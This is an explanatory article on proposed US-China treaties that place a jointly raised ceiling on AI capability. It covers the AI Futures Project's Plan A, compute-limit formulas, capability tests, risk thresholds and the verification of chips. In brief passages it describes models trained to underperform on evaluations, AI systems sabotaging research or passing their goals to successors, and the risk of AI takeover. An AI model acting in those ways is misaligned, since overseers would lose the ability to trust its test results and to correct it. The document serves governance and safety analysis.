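# Moving capability ceilings: how rival states could raise a shared limit on AI in verified steps

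## What a moving capability ceiling is

A moving capability ceiling is an upper limit on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be, which rival states agree on and later raise together. Its proponents mainly have the United States and China in mind. Each government lets the other check that companies on its territory stay below the limit. Once both are satisfied that the agreed conditions hold, they raise the limit by one step, at the same time and at the same rate, and the checking begins again at the new level. Development continues throughout, but both states give up the freedom to run ahead of each other. The most detailed version is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which a small group of forecasters released in July 2026.

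The limit applies to frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them by training, a process in which very large computers adjust a model using huge quantities of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for the later GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much. Compute is easier to measure than capability, so a treaty might limit compute to hold down capability. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. In a table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the American Grok 3 have almost the same capability score, although Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much compute to train.

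### The race problem

Suppose the American government concludes that its AI companies are moving faster than anyone can make their systems safe. It can order them to slow down, but it has no such power over Chinese companies, which would have a strong incentive to use the time to catch up and overtake them. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the Americans, except that China starts from behind. So both governments may want a slower pace but refuse to go first.

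Arms races have long had this shape, but AI systems can also do AI research. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American company concentrates on models that speed up its own research, to beat both China and its domestic competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say that their models already accelerate their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

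An example shows why that matters when the lead is small. Suppose one country is seven months ahead when its models start making research go ten times faster. By the time the other country reaches the same point seven months later, the leader has made seventy months' worth of progress at the old rate, or nearly six years' worth. The factor of ten is invented, but any speedup in research would make the same seven-month lead a larger gap in capability. Past some point, the gap may become a decisive lead, which is large enough for one state to impose its will on the other before the other can catch up. Some people expect AI research to feed on itself and produce runaway progress, which they call an intelligence explosion.

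Ramez Naam disputes the mechanism, arguing that returns in AI diminish so steeply that a runaway driven by software alone is improbable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answers Naam and other critics in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks Naam is wrong but grants that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so. A lead could also be lost to theft. American companies are far from secure against state hackers, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China holding the same systems almost at once.

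The problem remains despite both objections, because a government that sees even a modest chance of an intelligence explosion has reason to fear coming second, and its rival knows this.

### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead depend on what one measures, and they changed considerably during 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's aggregate measure of model capability, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months.

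The AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for the raw lead, about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The second figure matters more for any slowdown. It is longer because, the group argues, much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A halt would end the supply of new American algorithms and models. On 8 September 2026, three American government agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

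Newer measurements mostly fall in the same range. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also saw the gap widening, but an independent index that The Decoder compared with its results showed a fairly steady gap. Britain's AI Security Institute then found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had estimated a gap of six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

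In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in one set of coding tests. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* summarises a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who declared that China had caught up. The model ranked third in the world on one general index that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American releases, so the American lead had partly reopened.

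Some sources give the gap as a percentage difference in scores, which makes it look very small but doesn't convert into months, the measure that matters in a race. Stanford's AI Index had the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The most recent figure, around 3 per cent, comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Four to eight months is still the best-supported range for models that outsiders can test. The gap between the models companies run internally may be larger or smaller.

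### From a fixed cap to a moving one

Proposals to limit AI by treaty predate the idea of a moving ceiling. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision was a fixed cap, a worldwide ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. Because algorithms improve, developers get more capability out of the same compute each year, so the capability allowed under a fixed cap rises at a pace nobody chose. A fixed cap also gives no guidance on what to do when someone can show that a system above it would be safe.

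Plan A keeps the limit but has both countries raise it as part of the deal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. The mechanism's name comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. He wrote that there will be "a moving capabilities ceiling", which both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time, but the phrase does not specify what unit the ceiling is measured in. He presented the essay as his own opinion, without the group's official endorsement.

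### The course of Plan A

The authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander explains that in their story the American government makes only good decisions, by stipulation, while every other government behaves as the authors believe it would, including cheating when that would benefit it. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, according to the notes to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

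In the story, AI development at first continues on its present track. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the new administration makes a deal with China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side may inspect. Each country governs its own companies, without a world regulator, and everyone can verify what the others are doing.

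Kokotajlo reduces the policy to four principles. The first is to buy time by preventing intelligence explosions and letting research proceed at a more regular pace. The second is total research transparency, which means companies publish how they train their models, though customers keep their privacy. Transparency helps with the third, which is to spread AI widely, since other companies and countries can catch up when the frontier moves slowly and little about it is secret. The last principle is reversibility. Chips accumulate while the ceiling holds, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times the compute. Plan A therefore provides for destroying data centres built after the deal if it collapses.

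Under these rules the two countries scale up faster from the early 2030s. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train models and sell their services beneath the shared ceiling, and the systems are available to the whole world. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for stopping there. Such systems are similar enough to current ones that current methods of alignment, the work of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, may more or less carry over. If those methods fail, people can still contain the systems in guarded data centres and monitor them. Neither reason applies to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human at practically everything.

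During the halt, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Alexander says this stage lasts about ten years, although the scenario's dates also allow for closer to five. Around 2040, when the authors consider alignment solved, governments give AI systems certain final powers, such as a veto over launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Without the deal, the authors have superintelligence arriving in 2030. They chose the 2040 date partly to give the story an ending. Alexander says humanity should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it, and Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

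The word "slowdown" fits the scenario poorly, since the economy still grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33 and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. After 2032–33, nations cap growth at one doubling a year. This cap serves the same purpose as the ceiling. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, America's would be nine times as large as China's after a decade, and America could crush its rival without breaking any rule about AI models. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. When a critic took the plan for a simple pause, he replied that it recommends scaling quickly to the level of top human experts and pausing only then.

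### Bans, caps, pauses and one-sided pacing

People often confuse the moving ceiling with similar proposals, which differ from it in whom they bind and in what happens to the limit once it is set.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What happens to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or shutdown | All states | Frontier development ends, so there is nothing to raise |
| Fixed cap | All signatories | It stays at the agreed level |
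| Pause | One state or several | It stays at the current level for a time |
| One-sided pacing | One state's own companies | That state changes it as it sees fit |
| Moving ceiling | Both rivals | They raise it together, in steps that both can check |

These categories overlap in practice. Plan A includes a long pause, which is a ceiling that nobody raises for a time. The AI Futures Project also proposes a domestic pause as a stopgap until regulators have measures in place that let training resume.

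The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating the time at which AI systems above a specified capability appear. A state can do this alone. For example, the group suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule is a kind of ceiling that rises automatically as time passes, but it binds only one country. How long that country can keep it up depends on its lead. The group thinks domestic pacing gains at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. As an illustration, it supposes a 75 per cent risk of irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which careful domestic regulation could reduce to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group thinks a country that slowed down alone and still insisted on winning would have to accept substantial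 danger.

Even so, Kokotajlo now favours starting in the United States and then inviting China to do the same. Chinese progress relies on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow both. A regulator with some experience would also have more to offer in a negotiation.

### Why Plan A does not go slower

The authors would let the ceiling rise to expert level within a few years, which looks hasty if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. Astral Codex Ten explains why they would not spread the process over fifty years. Most of the reasons concern how long the agreement could last.

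The largest worry is that the agreement would collapse. Alexander points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Either side could also cheat. The paper assumes that each hides about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, by which time the open projects should have finished their work. Better technology also weakens any limit that relies on dangerous models needing large, visible data centres. Once a university department's hardware can train such a model, neither government can be sure what the other is running. Alexander's own further concern, left out of the main text, is that AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and those dangers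 accumulate while the world waits. He thinks this concern permits a somewhat longer delay than the others, though still decades rather than centuries.

These reasons vary in strength. The treaty record consists of two cases, and the longer-lived treaty lasted years longer than Plan A's whole timetable. The decade for a secret project is the authors' own calculation. It is harder to dispute that compute limits erode, but how fast they erode depends partly on policy, and Plan A already includes measures to slow the improvement of algorithms. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms advance, and guessed that in many possible futures this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

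Others would stop AI development altogether. The scenario includes this option as Plan S, for "Shut It All Down", and its authors have some sympathy for it. They passed over it because they expected such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for, though one of them conceded that it might be better than Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers, and to continue when they should back off. Mowshowitz reports that Soares still would not call the attempt hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

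## What the limit is set on

A capability ceiling is meant to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can measure that in a system that does not exist yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit the capabilities of the trained system. Their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits training compute instead, because no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do. Any ceiling therefore has to be set on a quantity that officials can measure and that tends to rise with capability. There are several candidates, and each leaves companies a different way to build more capable AI without breaking the rule.

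### Training compute

The MIRI draft has the most precise numbers, although it would forbid superintelligence outright instead of raising a ceiling in steps. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the plan in advance, give inspectors access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

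Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, has its own, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Without this limit, a company could take a large model from before the treaty and keep improving it. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have been published for anyone to download, so a treaty cannot stop people from running them, but it can forbid large modifications.

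Companies were already training models above the prohibited level when MIRI published the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they wanted a safety margin in case algorithms improved.

Compute is fairly easy to count. A developer can estimate the total before a run starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft therefore leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, unmonitored and requires owners to move anything larger into monitored data centres.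 Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, so to close this loophole the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard number format, whichever is higher.

The United States and the European Union have used training compute in their rules, though mainly to decide which developers must report to regulators. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

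A limit on training compute does not cover the compute used to run a finished model. Some models give better answers when given more time, and Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that developers may come to depend less on large training runs. Companies might also divide one large run among many small clusters, so the draft restricts research into this. But the main weakness of a compute limit is that better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

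### Why a rising ceiling can need a falling compute limit

Effective compute takes those improvements into account. Open Philanthropy, in a report on how quickly AI might automate the economy, describes it as a measure that combines compute with the quality of AI algorithms. Let C(t) be the training compute that the treaty allows in year t, and let g be the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Then effective compute is

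E(t) = C(t) × gᵗ

Suppose the two governments start from a limit of C₀ and agree that effective compute may grow by a factor of r each year. They want E(t) to equal C₀ × rᵗ, so the legal limit has to follow

C(t) = C₀ × (r/g)ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use g = 3 because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If governments start with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and agree to let effective compute double every year, they have to cut the limit by a third each year, because better algorithms alone would triple effective compute. After three years the limit is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they leave it at 10²⁶, effective compute rises 27-fold instead of the agreed eightfold.

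*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, gives a much higher estimate of g. It estimates that software efficiency is currently growing perhaps tenfold a year, or g = 10.

| FLOP | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed effective compute, r = 2 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
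| Legal training compute if g = 3 | 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Legal training compute if g = 10 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Effective compute under a frozen limit if g = 3 | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Effective compute under a frozen limit if g = 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |

In both cases the capability ceiling rises while the compute limit falls. The compute limit can rise only if the governments want capability to grow faster than better algorithms alone would raise it, which means r must be larger than g. With g = 3 and effective compute quadrupling each year, the limit would grow to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years. With g = 10 and the agreed doubling, it would fall below the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training altogether.

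A wrong estimate of g would do a lot of damage. If negotiators assumed 3 and the true value was 10, effective compute after three years would be 37 times what they had agreed. If they assumed 10 and the true value was 3, it would shrink to about a fifth of its starting level, and companies could no longer legally train a new model as good as their old ones.

The lower estimate has better support because it comes from a study of past models, whereas the LessWrong post gives its figure in passing. The think tank CNAS (2024) calculated that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so it fits a value of g near 3 better than one near 10. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer,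 the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. After another discovery of that size, a limit that falls on a fixed schedule would be far too high.

The best guess in Open Philanthropy's report was that going from AI that could perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute doubled each year, that increase would take about 13 years. Under a frozen compute limit, it would take a little over eight years with g = 3 and four years with g = 10.

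The formula works for a model that a company trains from scratch, because the whole run can use the latest algorithms. It is less suitable for a model that the company keeps training for years, because a new algorithm makes only later operations more productive. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* therefore adds up effective compute over time, weighting each operation by the algorithmic efficiency when it was performed. A treaty that limited each run separately would not account for this accumulation. MIRI's separate limit on post-training addresses part of the problem.

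### Slowing algorithms or restricting chips

Governments could avoid cutting the limit every year if they slowed algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and chip manufacturing. A technical body sorts the restricted research into work that nobody may do and work that may continue under monitoring. Medical AI and other specialised applications remain unrestricted. Developers who train models above 10²² FLOP may use only methods from an approved list. The drafters think states could police these rules because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

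Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the threshold would fall below one H100 after three years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a home computer would be large enough to need monitoring after roughly three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

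Plan A slows algorithmic progress by gentler means. Companies have to publish their research, so they gain less from each discovery because competitors can use it immediately. In the scenario, most progress comes from additional compute. This means a lower g in the formula, which lets the compute allowed under Plan A grow along with the ceiling. For example, if publication and regulation reduced g to 1.5 (an invented figure), effective compute could double each year while the legal limit rose to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years.

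Critics in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that publication would slow research enough. One thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to make spreading advanced AI knowledge a serious crime. Someone replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to harsher rules if the political will appeared. Another commenter pointed out that a breakthrough would do more harm under Plan A than in a world with few chips, because developers could apply it to all the compute accumulated in the meantime.

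The Lightcone contributor's alternative is to restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms advance. Officials could then count chips at the factory, which is easier than counting operations because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments would also need to deal with the chips already in use, either by removing some or by waiting for them to wear out.

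How well a limit on compute restrains capability depends on how much algorithmic progress itself needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a strong dependence. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. Both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in the paper's model implies that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Slower growth in compute would then delay capability by a corresponding amount. But the model assumes away the outcome that supporters of a ceiling fear most, a runaway driven by software alone, and the paper describes its experimental evidence as limited.

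*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* allows for such feedback and still finds a large effect. It considers an AI company that loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and final training. Progress between two capability milestones then takes about six times as long as it would with compute frozen at its old level, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate software engineering, the median slowdown is about fivefold. The post's assumptions lead to a simple formula for the slowdown N:

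N = 10^((α + β)/(1 + β))

Here α is how strongly research output responds to compute, and β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If improvements soon become very hard to find, progress slows by nearly the full factor of ten. If they do not become harder to find at all, progress slows by a factor of only 10^α, which could be much less. The modellers estimated α by polling AI researchers, so the sixfold figure partly reflects expert opinion.

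Restricting chips could also give other states more time to respond if one breaks out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments had dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They still chose to keep the chips, because the world would otherwise lose the safe uses of AI and they thought monitoring could work. A small legal stock also makes hidden chips matter more. Ten thousand hidden chips are a larger advantage when each side openly runs a hundred thousand than when it runs ten million.

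### A capability index

Officials could also test finished models and set the limit on their scores. The AI Futures Project suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a version focused on risky capabilities such as automating AI research. Scores already reflect better algorithms, so nobody has to estimate g. A limit on scores would also treat models with similar abilities alike, however much compute each took to train. Governments or outside evaluators could do the testing if they had access to the models companies use internally as well as the ones they sell.

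But a score exists only after training, or at least after enough training to test an unfinished model. If a run produces a larger jump than expected, the developer already has a model above the ceiling when the result arrives. The group would mainly use the index to find out whether earlier limits were too loose. Regulators would watch the scores and tighten or relax limits on compute accordingly.

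Companies now have commercial reasons to score as high as possible on tests. Under a ceiling, they would want to appear just below it, and might train a model to underperform when tested on AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Some tests would need to remain private so that companies could not prepare for them.

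### Named dangerous abilities

A model with an ordinary overall score may still be exceptional at one dangerous task. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. States could name abilities like these in the ceiling and forbid models that have them, whatever their overall score.

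The think tank's own proposal would instead set limits on activities. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The proposal leaves the thresholds to later analysis. But it might help people who disagree about AI to compromise, since someone who expects no company ever to reach a threshold gives up little by accepting it.

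The weak point of a capability limit is its definition. The AI Futures Project would begin strict pacing at roughly the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. This is clear enough for a forecast, but the project warns that more dangerous milestones may have passed before everyone agrees that this one has. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. The draft avoids the need for such a test by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Any list of abilities also leaves out dangers its writers did not foresee.

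### The share of compute spent on research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several ways for the American government to control the pace of AI development at its own companies, and said they were also promising for an international agreement. One would regulate how companies use their chips. Each company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. In the simplest version, all of the compute would serve customers, which amounts to a pause.

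The publication requirement is there because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much of the work is both. A company that has to publish its results pays the full cost of any capabilities research it does on this compute, while all its competitors share the benefit. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which might make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The group would therefore start with a minimum of around 5 per cent, allow some exceptions, and raise the figure to 25 per cent once the arrangement produced more safety than capability.

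The group assumed in its model that the minimums begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, and that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the compute would. Capabilities research therefore in effect receives a tenth of the total. Most of the extra time in the model comes at relatively low levels of capability, which the group considers a drawback of its proposal. It would prefer to gain the time later, when haste is more dangerous and better AI systems could help with the safety work. The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut is only a rough guide to this policy's effect, because companies already use some of their compute for customers.

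Embedded evaluators would check that the customers were real and that companies were not using customer work to train their models. A company could, for example, pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and then buy the data back, or train on records of its customers' use. The proposal would forbid both. A company could also stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

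A percentage limit raises further problems between rival states. It does not cap the total, so a country that doubles its chips can also double its capabilities research. And if the agreement collapsed, companies could move the chips serving customers to research. A company that had kept to 5 per cent would then have up to twenty times as much compute for developing new models. The AI Futures Project considers this a greater danger for an international agreement than for a domestic one.

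### The models allowed to do AI research

The rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research would not restrict training. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress is faster at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones than under the compute shares, which is closer to what the group wants. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would probably have access to a new model before its developer could use it for AI research.

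The rule may also appeal to sceptics. The delay matters most if AI systems greatly speed up their own development, so people who expect little speed-up should also expect to lose little under the rule.

To enforce the limit, evaluators would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but companies could abuse them. A commenter on the project's post warned that capabilities could build up for months without any real-world evidence about whether the models were behaving as intended. The commenter added that it would be hard to say when training ends, and that companies that continually update their models could dispute the date.

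Age is also a poor measure of danger. Any model becomes legal for AI research after nine months, however capable it is, so how fast the ceiling rises still depends on what companies trained nine months earlier. The group mentions a more complicated alternative, a limit on the index score of models used for research. This would address the problem but bring back the difficulties of testing.

### Estimated risk

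All these quantities are proxies for the danger that governments want to reduce, so the AI Futures Project's last option limits the danger directly. Several outside organisations would each have employee-level access to an AI company and estimate the existential risk from its operations over the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a threshold, such as 1 per cent a month.

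The figure comes from the group's example of a 40 per cent total risk of AI takeover under careful domestic regulation. If three companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk every month, the total reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But it thinks keeping the risk to even 1 per cent might be hard during an intelligence explosion.

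The number could not be used unchanged in a treaty meant to last. Over ten years, three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk a month would bring the total risk to about 97 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent over the same period, each would have to stay below roughly 0.14 per cent a month, and assessors would have to tell such small probabilities apart.

A risk limit rewards precautions that the other limits ignore. A company could meet it by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. A company with a strong safety case could also advance quickly, so the AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle, though it also lists serious weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A monthly limit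 gives companies little reason to invest in safety research that takes years to produce results. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover counts as complete, which could be as early as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre or as late as when a billion people are dead. Assessors have had little practice from existing outside assessments, and the one the group cites as an example contains no numerical estimate of risk.

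### Comparing the quantities

| Limit on | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Room for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Falls as algorithms improve | High for large runs | Better algorithms, more compute when the model runs, scattered training |
| Chip supply | Depends on how much research needs compute | High for new chips, lower for existing ones | Hidden stocks, more efficient algorithms |
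| Capability index | High for the abilities it covers | Needs access to internal models | Deliberate underperformance, training for the test |
| Named abilities | High for the listed dangers | Depends on clear definitions | Disputed definitions, dangers not on the list |
| Shares of compute | Low, as totals can grow | Needs evaluators inside companies | Disguised customers, research relabelled as safety work |
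| Age of research models | Low, as any model becomes legal | Needs evaluators to judge each use | Disputed end dates, abuse of exceptions |
| Estimated risk | Highest if the estimates are sound | Low | Pressure on assessors |

The quantities most closely tied to the danger are mostly the hardest to check. The AI Futures Project would therefore start domestically with a pause or compute shares, then move to risk limits once competent assessors exist. An international agreement might last long enough to make the same transition, but the United States and China would find it harder to agree on assessors than a single government would. Bribery and favouritism are also easier to expose under a compute rule, because breaking it is a matter of fact, while an assessor's bias is hard to prove.

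A moving ceiling would probably work best as a limit on training compute that both governments regularly correct using capability tests. The limit would restrain companies before there was a new model to test, and the tests would show when better algorithms had made the limit too loose. The governments could agree on a FLOP figure while still disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, whereas a limit on risk would require them to settle much of that disagreement first.

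## Checking chips and data centres

A limit on training compute is useful only if each government can find out how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are used for. Auditors count new chips at the factories, and investigators trace those already sold. Owners then move all the chips into monitored data centres, where inspectors confirm how they are used. Gaps in the early checks weaken the later ones, because even a perfect inspection of a data centre cannot detect chips that never arrived there.

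The inspected country, or host, wants to reveal as little as possible. Its data centres hold its best AI models, its customers' data and perhaps military secrets, and the inspectors work for its main rival. So the two governments need tools that let inspectors answer narrow questions, such as whether a group of chips is training a large model, without learning anything else.

### New chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to rely mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to detect, and developers depend less on any single large site as they get better at spreading one training run over many. Chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to a UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier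 AI.

Under Plan A, the two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. The auditors would check how many chips leave and who receives them. They would not need to see chip designs or manufacturing methods, so companies could keep those secret. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, considers this the easy part, because all the important factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them, and similar restrictions on sales already exist.

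But American export controls govern the first sale of a chip, and confidence about where chips go is lost after that. Large numbers have reached China despite the controls. A joint system would have an advantage, because inspectors could compare the chips that left the factory with the ones that arrived at the data centres.

A count of new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so roughly 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If capacity kept growing at that pace after a deal, chips made before the deal would provide less than a tenth of the total within two years.

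### Existing chips and the 98.5 per cent estimate

Many existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Intelligence agencies can look for sites like this without the host's permission, which every other check requires. Investigators would trace the remaining chips to their final locations through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. The host's companies would have to open commercial files they normally keep private, but nobody would need to see what the chips were computing.

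According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that these methods could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He concludes that the United States and China could each be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were under inspection.

The group's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a commenter under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, describes the result differently. It assumes that the United States carries out the policy competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group is 80 per cent confident in this range.

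The top of the range is close to the 1.5 per cent that Alexander leaves unlocated, so his figure may be a cautious reading of the same model. But the range is a share of the world's compute, while his figure is a share of China's chips. If China held a tenth of the world's compute (an invented figure), 1.4 per cent of the world's total would be 14 per cent of China's own. The United States would have about 86 per cent of China's chips under inspection instead of 98.5. The condition about unambiguous evidence also matters, because American agencies might suspect a violation long before they could prove one.

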